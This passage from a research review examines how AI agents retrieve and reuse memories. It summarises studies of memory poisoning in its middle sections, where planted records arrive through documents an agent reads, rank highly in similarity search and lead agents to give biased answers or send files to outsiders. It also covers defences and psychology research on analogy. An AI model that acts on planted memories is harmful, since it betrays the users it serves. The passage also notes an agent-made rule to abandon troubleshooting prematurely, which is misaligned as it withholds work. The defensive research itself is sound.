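A warning also works only if the model follows it. In three tasks the researchers used as traps, the system supplied the warning and the correct procedure every time, but they note that success still depended on the model. They tested only DeepSeek models. They did not add the links to Hermes, and their list of opposites has no entry for living and non-living things, so it is unclear whether the rule would have prevented the −100.

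### Bad retrieval or bad adaptation?

In the Hermes case, the search returned the wrong procedure (bad retrieval), and the agent then used it without checking whether it suited the task (bad adaptation). A better search would have prevented this failure, but an agent can also adapt a record badly when the search has returned the right one.

In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated the two by presenting the same retrieved records in different forms. Their store held 252 successful ALFWorld runs, recorded when the simulation expected different syntax for some commands. For example, it might once have accepted "put egg on table" and now require "move egg to table". The agent received ten old runs for each of 134 new tasks.

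| What the agent received | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| No past runs | 72.4% | 87.3% |
| Old runs, unchanged | 20.1% | 69.4% |
| Old runs, cut to about 2,000 tokens | 23.1% | 80.6% |
| Old runs with updated commands | 82.1% | 88.1% |

The old runs cut the smaller model's success rate from 72.4% to 20.1%, although all of them had succeeded when the system recorded them. Updating the commands changed only 19 of 877 lines and more than reversed the loss. Shortening the runs hardly helped the smaller model, so length was not its main problem. Shortening them recovered more than half of the larger model's loss, so length probably mattered too for that model. GPT-5.4-mini also did worse with the unchanged runs, succeeding 59.7% of the time compared with 78.4% without them.

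These records have the opposite problem from a surface match. The order of steps was still right, but an outdated surface detail stopped the agent from using it. Better structural matching would not have helped, because the search had already found suitable runs. When Li and colleagues used fresh runs with current commands, the smaller model's success rate rose to 79.9%.

Their own system, MATE, replaces outdated commands automatically and trims the records to about a tenth of their length. It reached 81.3% with the smaller model and 93.3% with the larger. But it can replace only commands on a list someone has supplied, so it wouldn't detect a new change to the simulation.

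An agent can also gain nothing from a relevant past run. In *REM*, Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 99 software bugs from a benchmark that labels which past run is related to each bug. The agent fixed 23 bugs without memory. With a past run or its summary, it fixed between 22 and 24, even when the researchers supplied the labelled run directly, so a perfect search would not have helped with records in either form. When the researchers rewrote the labelled runs as short, structured documents, the agent fixed 26, but a difference that small could be due to chance.

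With the full runs, the agent took about 50 turns per bug instead of 70, and it produced 11 fixes in a form that the test system could not apply, up from 7. It seems to have explored less because it had the old run, and it did not solve more bugs. An unrelated summary did no visible harm, probably because the agent ignored it. The agent mentioned only 3% of the file and function names in unrelated summaries, compared with 46% in the summaries of labelled runs.

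### After the first wrong step

Agents are less likely to ignore a bad record when it gives plausible advice. Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026), in *The Compliance Trap*, wrote misleading advice for 77 tasks on simulated websites. The advice mentioned buttons and menus that existed, but it led to the wrong result. Five models could see the advice at every step.

Depending on the model, the agent followed the advice at the first step in 63% to 72% of tasks. It then succeeded in only 17% to 31% of those tasks, compared with 23% to 49% without the advice. The drop was statistically clear for only two models, Qwen3.5-27B (from 49.0% to 23.5%) and Gemini-3-Flash (from 46.3% to 27.8%). The other three followed the advice about as often, but they failed most of these tasks even without it.

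Bad advice can therefore do more harm to a more capable model, because that model would otherwise succeed more often. In the earlier tests with math problems, a bad example hardly affected a capable model, but an agent on a website may already have left the right page by the time it notices a mistake. The advice also harmed Qwen3.5-27B more when it stayed in view than when it appeared only at the first step.

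These figures overstate the risk in ordinary use. The researchers wrote the advice to mislead, and they chose the 77 tasks because a memory had changed the result for at least one of two Qwen models. On a full set of 684 tasks, automatically generated memories changed the success rate by −1.9 points for one Qwen model and +1.7 for the other. Accepting only memories with higher relevance scores didn't help; the changes were then −2.3 and −1.7 points.

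*The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) reports that memory consistently improved agents' reasoning but also made them more likely to act on coincidental patterns in past runs. One misleading retrieval could affect several later decisions.

### Errors written back into memory

Many agents also write down lessons from their runs, and they can misunderstand what happened. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) describes two mistaken lessons, neither planted by an attacker. One came from an agent that was on the wrong category page of a website, saw some filters there, and concluded that it had reached the right category. The other was to stop troubleshooting and pass the problem on after three failed explanations, even when there were still repairs to try.

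Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, note that deleting a faulty lesson may not remove the error. Suppose an agent has stored the rule "if you see filters, you are in the right category". It follows the rule in a new run, and the system stores that run. Later the agent looks through its past runs for lessons, sees itself relying on the filters, and writes the same rule again in different words. Deleting the original rule now leaves the run and the reworded rule in place. The researchers call this error reproduction.

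Their alternative is to keep the runs but not the rules. For each new task, the agent can derive guidance from relevant runs, and the system discards this guidance when the task ends. They compared this with a version that stored the guidance for later tasks.

| Model and test | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop (a simulated online shop) | 46.3% | 34.0% |
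| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Discarding the guidance worked better in all four comparisons, and the difference was largest for Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld. But reproduced errors may not be the reason, because guidance written for one task may not suit the next even if it contains no error and never leads to a new rule.

The researchers looked for more direct evidence by tracing each new rule back to its predecessors, the older rules the agent had in view during the runs that produced the new one. They flagged a rule as suspect if tasks that used it had a success rate at least five percentage points lower than tasks that didn't. In most of the six settings they examined, a new rule was more likely to be suspect if one of its predecessors was, by as much as 55 percentage points. Hard tasks could produce the same pattern, though,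 because rules that agents mostly use on hard tasks will look harmful, and so will the new rules that come from those runs.

Wang and colleagues also tested the immediate effect of wrong rules on 30 tasks with simulated apps. Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded in 23% of the tasks with no rules, 40% with useful ones and 20% with wrong ones. That is about five more tasks with useful rules than with none, and about one fewer with wrong rules. The test was too short to show whether wrong rules would have led the agent to write more of them.

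## Can an attacker exploit search by similarity?

An attacker can exploit search by similarity because a similarity score measures how closely a stored record resembles the query, not whether the record is true or where it came from. Bhowmik (2026) points out in *The Price of Safety* that a convincing false record can therefore rank as highly as a real one. Anyone who can add text to the store can influence what a search returns. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants a false or harmful record so that an agent later retrieves and follows it.

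Suppose the food pantry's assistant reads a company's web page, and something on the page causes it to store a false record. According to the record, the pantry gave families separate times through the company's paid booking service, and the volunteer coped. When the organiser next asks about queues, this record will score highly because it is on the right topic. Even its remedy of separate times is sound, and the paid service is the only part included for the company's benefit.

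The attack works only if the search returns the planted record and the model then follows it. Embedding retrievers tend to rank short, literal and repetitive text higher, which can help an attacker get the record returned. Once it is returned, agents' tendency to follow past runs that resemble the new task can also help the attacker.

Early attacks of this kind targeted document stores for RAG. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) reports that in PoisonedRAG (2024), a handful of planted texts led a model to the attacker's chosen answer almost 90% of the time. AgentPoison (2024) extended the idea to agent memory by planting records that were retrieved when a request contained a particular phrase. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) argues that such attacks were impractical because the attacker needed direct access to the store or the agent. More recent attacks only require the agent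 to read a document that the attacker controls.

### False records of success

Srivastava and He attacked a data analysis agent from MetaGPT, an open-source framework, that used GPT-4o. They planted records of tasks that the agent had supposedly completed well. The records recommended unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping data checks, and reached the agent through a file that looked like ordinary project documentation but contained code, which the agent ran.

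The store held 100 ordinary records and 10 planted ones. For 12 typical requests, the search returned 48 records in total, of which 23 (47.9%) were planted. If planted records had been no more likely to come up than ordinary ones, about four of the 48 would have been planted.

The search combined the three best keyword matches with the three best embedding matches, so a planted record had to rank highly in only one of them. Srivastava and He think this made the attack more effective, but they didn't test either kind of search alone.

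The result concerns only the first condition. The paper describes the agent as imitating the planted records but reports no measurements of its behaviour. The researchers also wrote the 12 requests and the 100 ordinary records, so the planted records were not tested against an agent's real history. If an agent runs code from any document it reads, an attacker could use that code to do damage directly, which is a more urgent problem than the agent's memory.

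### How close the later request has to be

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured both conditions. In their attack, an assistant reads a document that makes it store a false memory about the user, such as a preference for a brand. The document is no longer present when the user starts a new conversation.

In half of the new conversations, the user asked about a topic close to the attacker's goal, and in the other half about something unrelated. A separate model, the memory manager, read the request and all the stored memories and picked the relevant ones. The overall success rate is the product of three rates: how often the assistant stored the false memory, how often the manager retrieved it, and how often the assistant's answer then reflected it. For GPT-5.4, on requests close to the attacker's goal, this was 94.0% × 95.7% × 45.6% = 41.0%.

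The table shows the results for attacks that aimed to change what the assistant said.

| Model | Stored (close) | Retrieved (close) | Used (close) | Overall (close) | Retrieved (distant) | Overall (distant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.0% | 95.7% | 45.6% | 41.0% | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 95.0% | 61.1% | 58.0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.0% | 87.5% | 82.5% | 52.0% | 7.2% | 0% |
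| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 96.7% | 83.1% | 73.9% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 99.0% | 94.9% | 73.4% | 69.0% | 7.0% | 1.0% |

The attacks succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of cases when the request was close to the attacker's goal, and in 0% to 1% when it was distant. Most of this gap comes from retrieval, but closeness also affected whether the models followed a planted memory in their input. When the researchers put every stored memory in the input, so that retrieval could not fail, the attacks succeeded in 41% to 80% of close cases but still only 0% to 5% of distant ones. Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that a model easily mistakes a planted memory on the right topic for useful background about the user.

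"Close" here means related in topic, which is surface similarity. The distant requests had nothing to do with the attacker's goal, so they didn't share its structure either. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an attack could succeed through shared structure alone.

The results were less reassuring for attacks meant to make an agent do something harmful, such as sending files to an outsider. With the memory manager, these attacks succeeded on 60% to 66% of close requests for four of the five models. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 3%, because it rarely stored such memories. On distant requests, the attacks succeeded 0% to 5% of the time for all five models.

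When an embedding retriever replaced the manager, it returned the planted instructions for at least 98% of distant requests, even though it selected only the top 5 of 40 to 60 memories. The researchers explain that requests to an agent tend to resemble instructions about work. The other memories were mostly ordinary facts about the user, so the planted one may often have been the only one that looked relevant to a work task.

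From these figures, the researchers estimate success rates of up to 27.5% for distant requests, with the highest rate for Gemini. That estimate is probably too high because it assumes that Gemini would follow the planted instructions as often as it did when the manager had judged them relevant, which was in 5 of 12 cases. With all memories in its input, Gemini carried out the attacker's goal in only 7% of distant cases.

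Retrieving more memories also makes a planted one more likely to appear. Planted memories meant to change what the assistant said appeared in the results for 3% to 6% of distant requests when the retriever returned 5 memories, and for 34% to 44% when it returned 15.

### Differences between memory systems

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five memory systems on sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The researchers planted one harmful instruction in something the agent read during the first task, then tracked its effects on later tasks. The table shows results for GPT-5.6-Luna, with a simple planted text and with one they tuned to each memory system.

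| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Followed when retrieved | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected, tuned text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 29.8% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 9.3% |

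In four of the systems, the agent followed the simple text in about a quarter of the tasks where the search returned it, so the differences between those four come almost entirely from how often the search returned it. With tuned text, whether the agent followed the text once the search returned it mattered more. For Letta, the retrieval rate rose only from 64.9% to 72.2%, but the share of those retrievals in which the agent followed the text rose from 23.6% to 64.1%.

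The researchers tuned the text against GPT-5.6-Luna and then tried it on three other models. The systems' vulnerability ranking changed somewhat, but A-MEM and Memora stayed among the more vulnerable and Graphiti was the least vulnerable with every model.

Competition from other records weakened the attack. In longer sequences that mixed all four kinds of task, the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations. The planted text then affected 0% to 5.3% of later tasks. Because each sequence contained many tasks, 45% of the sequences with Memora still had at least one affected task.

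A planted record can also multiply. When an agent follows one and the system stores the new run, memory holds a second copy of the harmful instruction. Agents copy errors back into memory in much the same way without any attacker. Yang and colleagues found copies of the harmful instruction in all five systems. They suggest that several records with the same instruction may make it look like an established practice.

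### Recording where a memory came from

In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) tested a defence that records the origin of each memory. Six models acted as an office assistant that paid invoices and sent reports. For each model, outside documents contained 150 planted items, such as a false bank account for a supplier.

Motwani compared three set-ups. The first had no defence. In the second, labels showed the model which memories came from the user and which from outside documents. In the third, software outside the model also enforced the labels, so the assistant could not act on a memory from an outside document until the user confirmed it.

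| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Labels only | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

When a model saw both a trusted and an untrusted memory and used one, it always used the trusted one. Llama and Terra made most of their errors when they had only an untrusted memory. With enforcement, every attack that still succeeded against Llama did so because the simulated user approved a planted value, which happened at one in ten such prompts. When the user approved half of them, the attack success rate against Llama rose to 15%.

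Enforcement meant more questions for the user. With no attacker present, the assistants completed 89% to 100% of requests correctly without involving the user before enforcement, and 86% with it, for every model. Enforcement interrupted 15 of the 105 requests (about 14%), because each of 15 genuine facts from outside documents needed one exchange with the user. An assistant that relies on more outside facts would ask more often.

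Motwani's system looked up memories by an exact topic label instead of by similarity, so the experiment provides little evidence about similarity search. The planted texts were also simple and were not adapted to the defence. But a rule based on a memory's origin works the same way however closely the memory resembles the request.

### Limiting what an agent can store

Developers can also try to keep planted records out of memory. Pulipaka and colleagues instructed assistants not to store anything just because of a request in a document. With the best version of these instructions, the share of planted memories about the user that were stored fell to between 0% and 6.2% across six models. When the researchers adapted the attack to this defence, the share rose to 64.6% for Kimi K2.6 and 25.2% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but stayed at zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

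*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes a stricter rule. New memories from untrusted sources go into a separate area, and only software outside the model can move them into trusted memory, in a fixed format. The drawback is that an agent can no longer keep free-form notes as trusted memories. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) explains that storing and retrieving a lot helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more chances.

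Srivastava and He suggest that an agent could attach a digital signature to each record of its own successful work and ignore unsigned records. They haven't tested this. A signature would exclude records that someone else wrote into the store, but it would not help if the agent followed bad advice from a document, judged the result a success and signed the record itself.

### Checking and repairing memories

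Another defence has a language model judge each retrieved memory before the agent uses it. Bhowmik tested this defence without an attacker, using long conversations between two people. The model rejected only 2.2% of the memories it judged, but each question drew on ten memories, so 14.9% of questions lost at least one. In a sample of 50 rejections, the memory's content did not justify 48, and 26 of those removed a memory relevant to the question.

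Despite this, accuracy did not detectably drop, and the check used only 3% more tokens. The model had to judge each memory without seeing the question or the conversation it came from, and Bhowmik suggests supplying both. The study included no attacks, so it doesn't show how much protection the check gives.

*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes DREAM, a defence that gives each record a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies its similarity score by that weight. DREAM adds small random changes to each stored embedding, measures how the embedding responds, and gradually lowers the weight of records that respond unusually. In tests of the AgentPoison attack on an agent that answers questions about health records, the agent retrieved the planted record in 100% of attacks with no defence, 74.9% with the earlier defence A-MemGuard, and 2.1% with DREAM. DREAM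 also took about half as long as A-MemGuard and used 38% fewer tokens.

DREAM detects unusual embeddings rather than harmful advice. Its random changes are equally likely in every direction, so apart from chance, two of its three measures depend only on the length of the stored vector. The third also depends on how close the vector is to the average of the store. Liu and colleagues tested DREAM mainly against existing attacks. Pulipaka and colleagues saw a drop in their own defence, which is a reason to be cautious about such results.

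An attack can be difficult to remove even after someone discovers it. In Motwani's tests without a defence, withdrawing the hostile documents left between 67% and 93% of the planted items in the agent's memory, because its notes didn't record which document they came from. With origin labels, no planted items remained. Motwani didn't measure how many genuine memories were also lost.

### Would matching by structure help?

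None of these studies tested structural matching as a defence. Graphiti comes closest, because it stores information as a graph of relations between people and things. It kept nearly all the planted texts but returned them least often. In one banking task Yang and colleagues examined, the graph held the exact planted text, but the search returned only facts about relations, and these didn't include the instruction. Graphiti was safer because of what it returned, so the result doesn't show that comparing the causes or methods in two cases would expose a false one.

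Structural matching would filter out planted records that share only a topic with the request. An attacker would then have to guess both the topic and the kind of problem the user will have. That is harder, but the attacker writes the whole record, including the causes and remedy it describes. The false pantry record has the same problem and remedy as the genuine one, so a structural matcher would probably rank it highly.

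A more careful check could test whether the remedy needs every step in the record. Staggering arrivals works without a paid booking service, so this check might catch the false pantry record. But genuine records also contain steps that are convenient rather than necessary, and removing them all would discard useful details.

Matching by structure might even extend an attack's reach. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, a planted memory usually had no effect when the topic was unrelated. But a search designed to find analogues in distant topics could return a false record about a theatre's cloakroom to the organiser of a food pantry.

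## Does storing abstract descriptions instead of raw examples help?

One way to keep surface details from misleading a search is to replace each raw case in memory with a description of its causes or method that leaves out the original people, objects and setting. Psychologists call this a schema. A schema for the story of the general and the fortress might be "if one strong force would do damage on the way, send several weak ones from different directions at once". Schemas can help both people and AI agents use distant analogues, but raw records often work better on familiar tasks.

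### Comparing two stories

In 1983, Gick and Holyoak had students form a schema by comparing two stories, one about the general and one about a fire chief who has a circle of firefighters throw their buckets of water at a blaze all at once. The students wrote down how the stories were alike and then tried the radiation problem. They solved it more often than students who had read only one such story, both before and after a hint. The better their description captured the shared solution, the more likely they were to solve the problem. Adding a statement of the principle to the two stories also helped, a result that Boyce and colleagues replicated in 2023.

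Two stories might help only because there are more of them to recall. Catrambone and Holyoak therefore varied both the number of analogous stories and whether students compared what they read (*Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, 1989). The 77 students tried the radiation problem immediately afterwards.

| What students read and did | Solved before a hint | Solved in total, with a hint |
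|---|---|---|
| Two analogues, compared | 47% | 68% |
| Two analogues, not compared | 16% | 74% |
| One analogue and an unrelated story, compared | 16% | 53% |
| One analogue and an unrelated story, not compared | 25% | 30% |

About 10% of students solve the problem without reading any story, so only the students who compared the two stories clearly benefited before the hint. Students who had read both stories without comparing them did just as well once they knew the stories were relevant. Comparing therefore helped students see the connection, not apply the solution.

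The benefit disappeared after a short break. In a second experiment, students spent about 30 minutes on an unrelated questionnaire before trying the radiation problem. Before getting a hint, 11% of those who had compared the stories solved it, compared with 10% of those who hadn't. After a week's delay, the figures were 7% and 6%. The students had not forgotten the solution, since 71% of those who had compared the stories and waited 30 minutes had solved the problem by the end, after the hint.

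Catrambone and Holyoak got students to make the connection after a week, but only by making several changes at once. Students read three stories instead of two and answered detailed questions about them, and the researchers reworded the radiation problem to stress a feature it shared with the stories. Because the rewording changed the new problem rather than students' memory of the stories, this result doesn't show that a better schema would have been enough.

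### Comparing new cases to recall old ones

A schema can also serve as the search query in place of the new case. *Reviving Inert Knowledge* (Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009) tested this with 124 management consultants. The consultants read about two negotiations that ended in a contingent contract, a deal whose terms depend on the outcome of a future event. Half compared the two cases, and the other half described each one separately. Everyone then tried to recall another example of the same principle, preferably from their own experience.

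The consultants who compared the cases were more likely than the others to recall a distant analogue (63% against 42%) and less likely to recall a case that had some surface similarity but only part of the structure (20% against 40%). Value billing, in which a firm charges a low fee and earns a bonus if its work pays off, was a good example from the consultants' own profession. All of them knew about it, but only 19 mentioned it.

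People rarely made the comparison without being asked. Although the two cases were on consecutive pages, only 17% of the second group linked them. In a later experiment with 50 business students, those who read two cases without comparing them recalled no better examples than those who read just one.

Some consultants may have made up an example to fit the principle. To rule this out, the researchers gave 73 undergraduates seven negotiations to read, including one contingent contract. Two others had only a surface resemblance to the cases the students would see later. One was about two sisters with a gardening shop, for example, and a later case was about two brothers who inherit a farm. After half an hour, the students read two new contingent contracts and tried to recall the best match for each from the original seven.

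| What students recalled | Compared the new cases | Read them separately |
|---|---|---|
| The contingent contract | 27% | 6% |
| A surface match | 30% | 78% |

The first row amounts to 10 students against 2, and the instructions may account for part of that difference. Students in the comparison group looked for one story that matched both new cases, while the others looked for a match to each case in turn. The sisters resemble the brothers in one new case but not the people in the other, so asking for a match to both already makes the story about the sisters a weaker choice.

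In a final experiment, 227 students read the fortress story and, at most about 25 minutes later, tried to solve the radiation problem. Of those who compared it with a fire-fighting problem, 31% solved it, against 5% of those who worked on the two problems separately. But the comparison group had been told that one strategy would solve both problems, and only 18% of that group reported thinking of the fortress. The comparison may have helped many of them work out the answer without recalling the story.

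### Why removing surface details changes the search

Gentner and colleagues reproduced the effect in MAC/FAC, the model with a fast filter and a slower structural matcher. When the query was a whole story, the model returned the analogue in 1 of 14 searches and a surface match in 13. When the query was a schema the program had extracted from two analogous stories, the model returned the analogue in 6 of 7 searches and a surface match in 2.

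In the simplified hawk example, memory holds only the betrayal and kingdom stories. The kingdom story has the right causes, but the filter removes it because it scores 0.78 and the betrayal story scores 1.00.

Now remove the attributes HUNTER and BIRD from the query. Its content vector has a 2 for CAUSE and a 1 each for ATTACK, GIVE and PROMISE, so its length is √7. Both stored stories now get the same score:

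7 / (√7 × 3) = 0.88

Both pass the filter, and the matcher prefers the kingdom by 14 points to 8.

Storing a schema helps less than searching with one. When the query is the full new story, a stored schema scores 0.88. That is higher than the kingdom story's 0.78 but lower than the betrayal story's 1.00, because the query still contains a hunter and a bird. In the researchers' simulation, the model returned the stored schema in 57% of searches, surface matches also in 57%, and analogues in 14%. This matters for AI agents because developers usually abstract the stored runs but not the query.

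### Household tasks without object names

Krishnan (2025), in *A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents*, tested abstract records in ALFWorld, the simulation of household chores. The store held 78 runs by a scripted expert. Of the 36 queries, 18 were familiar, with objects that appeared in the stored runs, and 18 were unfamiliar, with objects that did not.

GPT-5 summarized each run without naming any objects. Here is one of Krishnan's example records next to a summary of the same procedure, both slightly reworded.

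| Record of the run | Summary |
|---|---|
| Task: place a heated plate in the fridge. Objects: plate, fridge, microwave. 17 actions: look, go to toaster 1, … | Find where the item is kept, go there, take it, find a heating appliance, heat the item, find cold storage, put the item in it. |

The search returned five runs for each query, and GPT-5 rated their relevance from 1 to 10, with 6 or more counting as relevant. Krishnan then calculated the average precision of each list. For each relevant result, this measure takes the share of results up to and including it that are relevant, then averages those shares. For example, if only the first and third results are relevant, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83. The mean average precision is the mean of these scores over all queries.

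| What the search compared with the query | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of task details, actions and summary combined | 0.844 | 0.592 | 30% |
| Words, weighted by rarity (BM25) | 0.815 | 0.469 | 42% |
| Embedding of task details and actions | 0.794 | 0.565 | 29% |
| Words, unweighted | 0.780 | 0.456 | 42% |
| Embedding of actions only | 0.756 | 0.488 | 35% |
| Embedding of summary only | 0.754 | 0.671 | 11% |

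The summaries scored lowest on familiar queries and highest on unfamiliar ones, so which representation is better overall depends on how often an agent meets new objects. In this test, which had equal numbers of both kinds of query, the combined embedding averaged 0.718 and the summary 0.713, practically a tie.

The summaries may have worked because they leave out objects, such as the plate, but keep verbs, such as "heat". Rashid and Kellis found with their crude reranker that matching verbs alone can improve results in ALFWorld. Removing the names of objects might help much less in mathematics, where the wording seldom names the method so directly.

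### How far to trust the benchmark

With only 18 queries of each kind, a few unusual ones could shift the averages noticeably. Familiar queries also had more relevant runs to find, which probably explains part of the drop for every method. That difference can't easily explain why the summaries dropped least, since all six methods were tested on the same queries.

Krishnan built a second test to remove this imbalance, with 336 runs and 40 queries that each had at least eight relevant runs. But summarising those runs with GPT-5 would have cost too much, so the main result about summaries has not been tested on them. The embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is small and old. Newer models did much better in Rashid and Kellis's tests on the same 336 runs, and they might gain less from summaries.

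A further problem is that GPT-5 both wrote the summaries and judged which runs were relevant. When people judged 200 of the retrieved runs for unfamiliar queries, their agreement with GPT-5 had a kappa of 0.178, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-5 rejected 89.5% of the 152 runs that people called irrelevant. These figures imply that it accepted only about a quarter of the 48 that people called relevant.

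Krishnan explains that people gave credit for partly useful runs, while GPT-5 gave credit only when the whole procedure matched. He argues that this strictness affects all methods equally, but it could favour summaries, because a summary describes the whole procedure and little else.

### Do agents complete more tasks?

Better retrieval is useful only if it helps the agent do its tasks. In *LifeMem*, a language model groups past runs by workflow, even across different environments, and writes a "skill" for each group, which is a short description of the method its runs share. For a new task, the system retrieves similar runs from the same environment, along with their groups' skills. The table gives average scores out of 100 on nine sets of tasks, including household chores, online shopping and database questions.

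| Model | No memory | Skills only | Past runs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.8 | 37.6 | 42.8 | 44.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41.1 | 43.5 | 47.1 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.0 | 39.7 | 43.9 | 46.5 |

Skills alone beat no memory, but raw runs beat skills with all three models. Adding skills to the runs gained only 0.9 to 2.6 more points. An agent probably needs the runs to see which commands an environment accepts, because a general skill leaves those out.

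Skills were more useful when the task was new. After training on customer service for a shop, GPT-4o-mini handled 38% of requests to an airline with skills alone, 32% with no memory and 26% with an older system that retrieves raw runs. On a new fact-checking task, the figures were 47%, 40% and 38%. The differences were smaller with DeepSeek, and skills alone only tied with the older system on fact-checking. The airline test had 50 requests, so GPT-4o-mini's six-point gain over no memory amounts to three requests.

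*Learning How to Remember* describes a system that learns to write abstract memories. A small model writes several versions of each memory, as plain text, lists, chains or trees, at different levels of detail. The agent tries tasks with each version, and training favours the versions that led to success in fewer steps.

| Model and test | No memory | Raw runs | Learned abstractions |
|---|---|---|---|
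| Qwen3-8B, ALFWorld, familiar rooms | 55.0 | 67.1 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, ALFWorld, new rooms | 56.3 | 72.4 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, ALFWorld, familiar rooms | 62.9 | 74.3 | 90.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, ScienceWorld | 19.2 | 17.6 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, ScienceWorld | 43.7 | 41.7 | 48.6 |

These are the strongest results for abstraction, and they include familiar rooms, where Krishnan's results suggest raw records would do better. But on ALFWorld, the last two columns differ in more than abstraction, because the learned memories combine summaries of successful runs with lessons from failures. With summaries of successes alone, Qwen3-8B scored 68.6% in familiar rooms and 72.4% in new ones, almost the same as with raw runs. So most of the gain over raw runs appeared only when the researchers added the lessons from failures.

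On ScienceWorld, the researchers used only the lessons from failures, because summaries of successes often made the agent worse.

### What an abstraction leaves out

An abstract description can lose the detail that decides whether a case applies. "Spread the arrivals when you cannot add staff" helps an organiser apply a lesson from the theatre cloakroom to the food pantry. But it leaves out that a theatre controls when each row leaves, so someone who stored only the lesson can't tell from it that a pantry may lack that control.

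Removing object names can also make opposite procedures look the same. If a summariser turns both "find a living thing" and "find a non-living thing" into "find an item of the required kind", the search can no longer distinguish them. Even a system such as STRATA, which warns agents about opposite procedures, would have no difference to warn about.

The summariser has to decide what matters before the next task is known, and the quality of its decisions measurably affects results. In *Learning How to Remember*, Qwen3-32B succeeded on 90.7% of ALFWorld tasks when a small model trained to write memories supplied them, 86.6% when Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote them, and 83.6% when the small model wrote them before training. In *LifeMem*, human annotators found that 91% of the runs in a sample of groups followed their group's main workflow, so about one run in eleven was in the wrong group and could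 have distorted that group's skill.

People face the same difficulty. Gentner and colleagues mention earlier work of theirs in which giving people a negotiation principle and one example helped them in a later negotiation only if they compared the two. An abstraction may not help much if the person given it hasn't worked out how it fits a real case. This also gives reason to doubt that schemas simply supply the familiar categories that recall depends on in the ADAPTER model.

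Even an accurate summary omits surface details that help find cases that are similar in every way. When Gentner and colleagues added such cases to the simulated memory, a whole story always retrieved its close match, while a schema did so 71% of the time.

A system can keep both versions, but much depends on how it combines them. Krishnan's combined embedding put the summary and the raw details into one vector, and its score was 30% lower on unfamiliar queries than on familiar ones, about the same drop as for the raw details alone (29%). A system could instead search the summaries and then give the agent the full run, so that the details don't affect the search but the agent can still check them. Krishnan tested only retrieval, and *LifeMem* searches the raw runs, so neither shows how well this would work.

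*Learning How to Remember* stores memories at several levels of detail and uses the detailed ones for similar tasks and the abstract ones for less similar tasks. In BabyAI, a grid world unlike ALFWorld, detailed memories from ALFWorld lowered the success rate from 16.7% to 13.5%, while abstract ones raised it to 17.7%. These percentages would fit a test of 96 tasks, in which case the abstract memories added only one success.

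The system also uses a similarity score for the task descriptions to choose how much detail to give. A surface match would get a high score, so the system would treat the new task as familiar and supply the misleading record in full detail.

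## Does checking structure at search time help?

Checking structure at search time can help a great deal if the first search has found a suitable case and the check looks for the right relation. The two main ways to add such a check are to have a language model reorder the first results by shared method and to train the retriever on queries that take reasoning to match with the right text.

### Reordering results by method

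In *Retrieved but not ranked*, Rashid and Kellis tested three language models (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GLM-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5) as rerankers, alongside the crude one that compared only wording. They gave each language model a query and the ten texts that an embedding model had ranked highest. For mathematics, they told the model to ignore shared names, numbers, wording and story, and to pick the one candidate that needs the same method as the query. The model's pick moved to first place, and the other nine kept their order.

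The researchers measured the benefit as the share of the recoverable gap that a reranker closes:

share = (Hit@1 after − Hit@1 before) / (Hit@10 − Hit@1 before)

For example, the Gemini embedding model ranked the easy equivalent first for 12.2% of queries and in the top ten for 97.6%, so a perfect reranker of the top ten could raise the first-place share by 85.4 points. Reranking with Haiku raised it to about 61.8%, a gain of 49.6 points, or 58.1% of the possible gain.

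The table shows the share of the gap each reranker closed. The ranges cover the embedding models that supplied the candidates. In the household tasks, a correct match had to involve a different object from the one in the query.

| Reranker | Mathematics, easy | Mathematics, hard | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58–63% | 5–7% | 44–48% |
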